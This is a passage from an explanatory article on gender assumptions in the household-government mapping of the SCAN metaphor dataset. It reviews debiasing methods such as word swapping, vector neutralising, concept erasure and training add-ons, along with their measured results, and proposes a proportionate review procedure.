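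It performed worse on unfamiliar text. An expert checked 100 pairs from tweets about immigration that nobody had labelled for metaphor. The F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, was 64 out of 100, compared with 82 on the standard collection.

The method could detect "nursed" in "the governor nursed the economy back to health". It would miss "the governor is the father of the state", because the metaphor is in a noun. It might also miss "penetrate" in a description of sperm entering an egg, since Leto and colleagues don't count a verb as metaphorical when it refers directly to a physical action. A search for gendered nouns would find "father" but neither verb, so a maintainer would need both methods.

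People still have to decide which of the results depend on a stereotype. Leto and colleagues had two annotators check the language model's interpretations of 300 metaphors. Their agreement ranged from 0.61 for immigration to 0.87 for abortion, where 1 is perfect. Agreement about gender could be even lower, because annotators would have to judge an assumption that the text often leaves unstated. At least two trained people should therefore read each item, and the dataset should keep their disagreements, not just a final verdict.

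### What the documentation should record

The SCAN paper includes a warning about gender roles, but the data card for the Hugging Face copy does not. Putting the warning in the data file itself would make it harder to lose when the data is copied.

The documentation should also give the source of each mapping. The SCAN paper names its sources only as a group, which includes a catalogue by linguists, a study of British and German debates about Europe, and *The Little Blue Book*, a 2012 guide by Lakoff and Elisabeth Wehling to "thinking and talking Democratic". Users can't tell whether a given mapping came from the scholarly catalogue or the handbook for one American party, which are different kinds of evidence about how people speak.

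An entry for the household mapping could be short:

In the household → government mapping, three of the six matches contain "father" and none contains "mother". The mapping assumes a household with servants and one male head. It is in English only, and its source and period are unknown. The mapping can be used to test knowledge of the metaphor, but a correct answer does not measure gender bias. It should be reviewed before it is used for training.

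The dataset's overall documentation should add the number of gendered items, the method of counting them and a list of changes between versions. The list matters because the Hugging Face copy merged some mappings, which placed a father among a ship's crew.

### Swapping gendered words

Editing a dataset of 449 analogies can't do much about associations that a model learned from billions of sentences. Counterfactual data augmentation is a way to work on ordinary text as well:

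1. Select sentences that contain a gendered word and a role, such as "The manager was taken aback by her directness."
2. Replace each gendered word with its counterpart, which gives "The manager was taken aback by his directness."
3. Keep both versions.
4. Train the model further on the combined set.

If a collection has 90 sentences with "governor" and "he" and 10 with "governor" and "she", the combined set has 100 of each.

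Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, tested this on BERT and two related models. They took sentences from news articles that mentioned one of 60 occupations, added the swapped versions and continued pretraining on between 6,000 and 7,000 sentences for each pair of words. Then they hid the pronoun in 51 sentence patterns, such as one about somebody who dreams of being a good engineer, and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she":

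$$\frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}\left|\frac{1}{51}\sum_{i=1}^{51}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

Here i stands for the sentence pattern and j for the occupation. A score of 0 means that the model has no average preference between the pronouns for any occupation, and a score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as probable as the other. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, so the typical ratio fell from about 2.4 to 1.06. For "his" and "her", the score fell from 2.51 to 0.36 and the ratio from about 5.7 to 1.3. The model remained about 92 percent accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive.

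This is a large effect, but the training sentences contained the same 60 occupations as the test. The model may have learned to balance those words without changing how it treats other occupations, such as governor or general. Hossain and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model for each pair of words, and they left "father" and "mother" for future work. They did not test metaphors or the kind of model that now writes text for users.

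### Where swapping fails for metaphors

| Original | After swapping | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The governor said he would resign. | The governor said she would resign. | An ordinary sentence |
| the father of the nation | the mother of the nation | A rarer phrase, usually an honorary title |
| to grandfather a regulation | to grandmother a regulation | No established meaning |
| a daughter cell | a son cell | Not a term in biology |
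| The sperm penetrates the egg. | No change | The stereotype remains |

Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of grandfathering a regulation. "To grandfather" has a figurative sense, to exempt existing arrangements from a new rule, and "to grandmother" does not. A model trained on equal numbers of both would learn a usage that English speakers don't have. "Mother of the nation" is a less obvious problem because the phrase exists. Swapping gendered words would make it as common as "father of the nation" in the training text, and the model would no longer learn that writers have mostly imagined founders and rulers as fathers.

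The sentence about the egg and the sperm presents the opposite difficulty, because it has no gendered word to swap, and exchanging "sperm" and "egg" would make the biology false. Someone would have to rewrite the verb without introducing another stereotype. Martin thought that "captures and tethers", for example, introduced one.

Swapping gendered words can cause errors even in literal sentences. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, the swap changes Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, into "Cynthia Geithner", and "this guy" into "this feminine". A few such errors among thousands of sentences may do no harm, but they show that a list of word pairs doesn't guarantee good English or true statements.

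It would be safer to swap words only in literal sentences about unnamed people and leave metaphors, quotations and history alone. That requires a program that can tell literal sentences from metaphorical ones, but current detectors would misclassify many sentences in unfamiliar text.

### Neutralising a word vector

Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the vectors instead of the text. Their method removes the gender component from every word that ought to be neutral and then restores the vector to a length of 1:

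$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

In the invented example, removing the gender component changes "governor" from (0.2, 0.98) to (0, 0.98), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. Its cosine with both "father", at (0.6, 0.8), and "mother", at (−0.6, 0.8), is now 0.8.

The cosines match only because these two vectors are mirror images. Suppose instead that "father" were (0.8, 0.6) and "mother" (−0.28, 0.96). The neutral "governor" would have a cosine of 0.6 with "father" and 0.96 with "mother". A further step, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call equalising, gives both words the average of their non-gender parts, here 0.78, and places them at equal distances on either side of zero on the gender axis, at about (0.63, 0.78) and (−0.63, 0.78). Equalising also erases the special meaning of "to grandfather", because it leaves "grandfather" and "grandmother" with no difference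 except gender.

After debiasing of the Google News vectors, crowd workers judged 6 percent of the top 150 automatically generated analogies stereotyped, down from 19 percent. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed. For "he is to doctor as she is to X", the program now returned "physician" instead of "nurse", though it still couldn't return "doctor" because it wasn't allowed to repeat a word from the analogy.

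### Bias that survives in the neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg objected that neutralising hides the bias without removing it. It makes a similar small change to "nurse" and "receptionist", so the two words stay close together even though neither is now closer to "she" than to "he".

"Lipstick on a Pig" tested whether neutralising word vectors removes their gender bias. It took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and used a program to sort their neutralised vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before neutralising. The number of male-leaning words among an occupation's neighbours also still correlated with the occupation's original bias, at 0.61 instead of 0.75. Another method, which was designed to confine gender to one number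 in each vector during training and then discard it, left clusters that matched 85.6 percent of the time.

These results show that a score of zero on the gender axis is poor evidence of neutrality. A program that ranks job applicants could still favour men by learning from words that men use more often. The results don't prove that all the remaining similarity is prejudice, though. Nurses and caregivers do related work, so their vectors should be close whatever anyone believes about women. The experiments also used the most extreme words, which are the easiest to sort.

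The objection is more serious for a metaphor. Comparing government to a household connects many words that have no gender by definition, such as "servant", "secretary" and "parliament", so neutralising "governor" would leave most of those connections in place.

### Erasing a concept more thoroughly

Later researchers have tried to remove all the information about gender that a classifier could use. *LEACE* (2023) describes a method that protects completely against linear classifiers, which separate groups with a flat boundary. It changes the vectors as little as possible, subject to the condition that both groups have the same average:

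$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{male}]=\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{female}]$$

In an experiment with BERT's vectors for short biographies, a linear classifier could predict the subjects' gender no better than chance after mitigation.

Two groups of words can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If half of the male words are at −1 on some axis and half at +1, while all the female words are at 0, both averages are 0. But a classifier with a curved boundary can still identify the female words, because they are the only ones at 0. According to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022), information can leak even when the system that later uses the vectors is linear.

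Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, call protection against classifiers with curved decision boundaries largely an open problem. Their method tries to match the whole distributions of the two groups instead of just the averages, and they tested it on data including nearly 22,000 GloVe vectors for male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more information about gender but also more about everything else.

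*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this trade-off is sometimes unavoidable for linear methods, namely when the information to remove is associated with the information to keep. Suppose everyone in a collection of biographies is a surgeon or a nurse, and 80 percent of the men but 30 percent of the women are surgeons. A useful score for occupation might average 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses. It would then average 0.8 for men and 0.3 for women, which reveals gender.

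One way to make the averages equal is to give surgeons and nurses the same score, but that makes the score useless. Another is to lower every man's score by 0.25 and raise every woman's by 0.25, so that both groups average 0.55. But male surgeons then score 0.75 and female surgeons 1.25, so anyone who knows that a person is a surgeon can tell their gender from the score. He et al. found such leaks in experiments with chest X-rays and photographs of faces, not text, though the proof doesn't depend on the kind of data.

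The words in the household metaphor pose a similar problem if old writing associates authority with men. Removing gender from the vectors might also remove part of the similarity between "father" and "governor". Nobody has measured how much of the metaphor would remain.

### Training a model to ignore stereotypes

Methods for current language models usually change how the model responds instead of editing one vector at a time. For example, *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on for each of three models. It first used another language model to reduce existing examples of gender bias to 3,953 short statements of stereotypes, each with a fair counterpart. For the claim that women lack technical competence, the counterpart describes competence as a matter of individual skill.

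During training, the model predicts a response to the same neutral task with and without a stereotype in the prompt. The method penalises the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^{s}\,\|\,p^{0})=\sum_y p^{s}(y)\,\ln\frac{p^{s}(y)}{p^{0}(y)}$$

If the model gives "he" and "she" equal probabilities without the stereotype and 0.8 and 0.2 with it, the divergence is about 0.19. If training changes the second pair to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to 0.02. But a model that predicts "he" 80 percent of the time with or without the stereotype has a divergence of zero, although it is biased. Lan and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which pulls the predictions towards those the model makes when given the fair counterpart. The add-on operates only when a user's text is similar enough to a stored stereotype.

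| | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Maths questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 59.1 → 55.6 | 67.5 → 64.4 | 80.9% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.5 → 56.3 | 67.5 → 67.0 | 79.6% → 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 59.4 | 70.7 → 68.1 | 84.2% → 80.9% |

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet both measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative, and the ideal score is 50. Phi-4-mini's score moved 38 percent of the way to that ideal on CrowS-Pairs and about 18 percent on StereoSet, so most of the associations remain. The improvement came with a small drop in accuracy, from 92.4 to 89.5 percent, on BBQ questions whose text doesn't contain enough information to decide.

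Acmite's selectivity protects unrelated tasks. When the add-on was always active, Phi-4-mini answered only 77.7 percent of the maths questions correctly. This selectivity could be a weakness with metaphors. A sentence that compares a government to a household may not resemble any stored statement about men or women, so the add-on might stay off. Lan and colleagues did not test metaphors, and they treated gender as binary.

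### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) tests whether this weakens their stereotyped associations. Each model received a shuffled list of words, such as words about careers and families, and had to put a name like "Ben" or "Julia" next to each one. A score of 1 means every word went with the stereotyped group, 0 means no overall pattern, and −1 means a complete reversal.

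Across fifteen stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health, reasoning lowered the average score from 0.488 to 0.299. Nearly all of the change came from two companies' models:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result isolates the effect of reasoning better than the OpenAI result, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, which may also differ in other ways. All of these models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

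Reasoning did not weaken all associations. Apsel and Jones also tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but often occurs near words for bad things, and "restore", which often occurs near words for good things. Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations. Among the social stereotypes, it had a large effect on career and family but almost none on skin tone. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because "dark" and "light" also have common meanings unrelated to people.

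If that explanation is right, reasoning helps most when a model can recognise a stereotype. Metaphors make this difficult, because a sentence comparing a governor to a father appears to be about government rather than gender. A user could ask the model to check a metaphor for assumptions about gender, but no experiment has established that this would change what it writes afterwards.

### When avoiding gender leaves women out

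A model that avoids gendered words can look neutral and still leave women out. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete 23,800 very short stories about a talking animal that sets off for a place such as a river or a kitchen. The prompt did not specify the animal's gender. An earlier survey had asked 1,327 people to complete almost the same story, always with the river. The fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories:

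| Main character | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No gender, or "it" | 46.7% | 65.6% |
| Male | 39.8% | 31.6% |
| Female | 13.4% | 2.8% |

The models avoided gender about 1.4 times as often as people did. Across all four places, they avoided it 57.2 percent of the time, only 1.2 times the rate for people. The difference in female characters was much larger, with about eleven male animals for every female one in the models' writing and about three in people's. The models would have looked fairer than people in a test that counted only male characters.

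Finkley and colleagues argue that efforts to make models neutral may be erasing women, and they recommend a more equal distribution of characters instead. Their figures only partly support the first claim. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, in 85.3 percent of its stories, yet it had the second-highest share of female animals, 3.2 percent. GPT-5.1 avoided gender least often, in 33.0 percent of its stories, but only 1.8 percent of its animals were female. Neutral wording evidently can't be the only reason female characters are so rare. The study also can't show whether developers trained the models to avoid gender or whether "it" is just a common word for an animal.

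Replacing "father" with "parent" in SCAN would reduce the number of men without adding any women. If a model still defaults to a man whenever it has to pick a gender, a neutral dataset would make that harder to notice. An evaluation should therefore count male, female and neutral answers separately.

### A proportionate procedure

SCAN has few gendered items, so the effort should start small and grow only if measurements justify it. Few of the steps have any direct support from experiments on metaphors:

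| Step | Evidence from metaphors |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the items, or search larger collections for gendered nouns and metaphorical verbs | Tests of software for verbs, but not for gendered metaphors |
| 2. Label each item's assumption and document its source | None on whether labels change a model |
| 3. In tests, accept several answers and report "father", "mother" and "parent" separately | SCAN's scoring allows alternatives, but no published results for this comparison |
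| 4. Before training, make one copy of the model with the items and one without, and compare them on sentences that mention no household | Experiments that masked metaphors in harmful advice, but none on gender |
| 5. If the copies differ, remove or rewrite the items, and add swapped versions of literal sentences | None, since tests of swapping used literal sentences about occupations |
| 6. If a gap remains, try an add-on such as Acmite | None |
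| 7. Check that the model still understands the metaphor and still writes about women | None |

Someone who only publishes the dataset can stop after the third step. These steps take a few days at most for a collection the size of SCAN, and they don't remove any information.

A developer who trains on the data should continue to the comparison in step 4 and repeat it several times. If the items make no measurable difference to how the model writes about governors, the developer has no reason to alter the model because of them. If they do make a difference, the obvious first remedy is to remove them, since the developer has already trained a copy without them. If the model still preferred "he" for governors after that, the cause would be its earlier training, and editing SCAN could not correct it.
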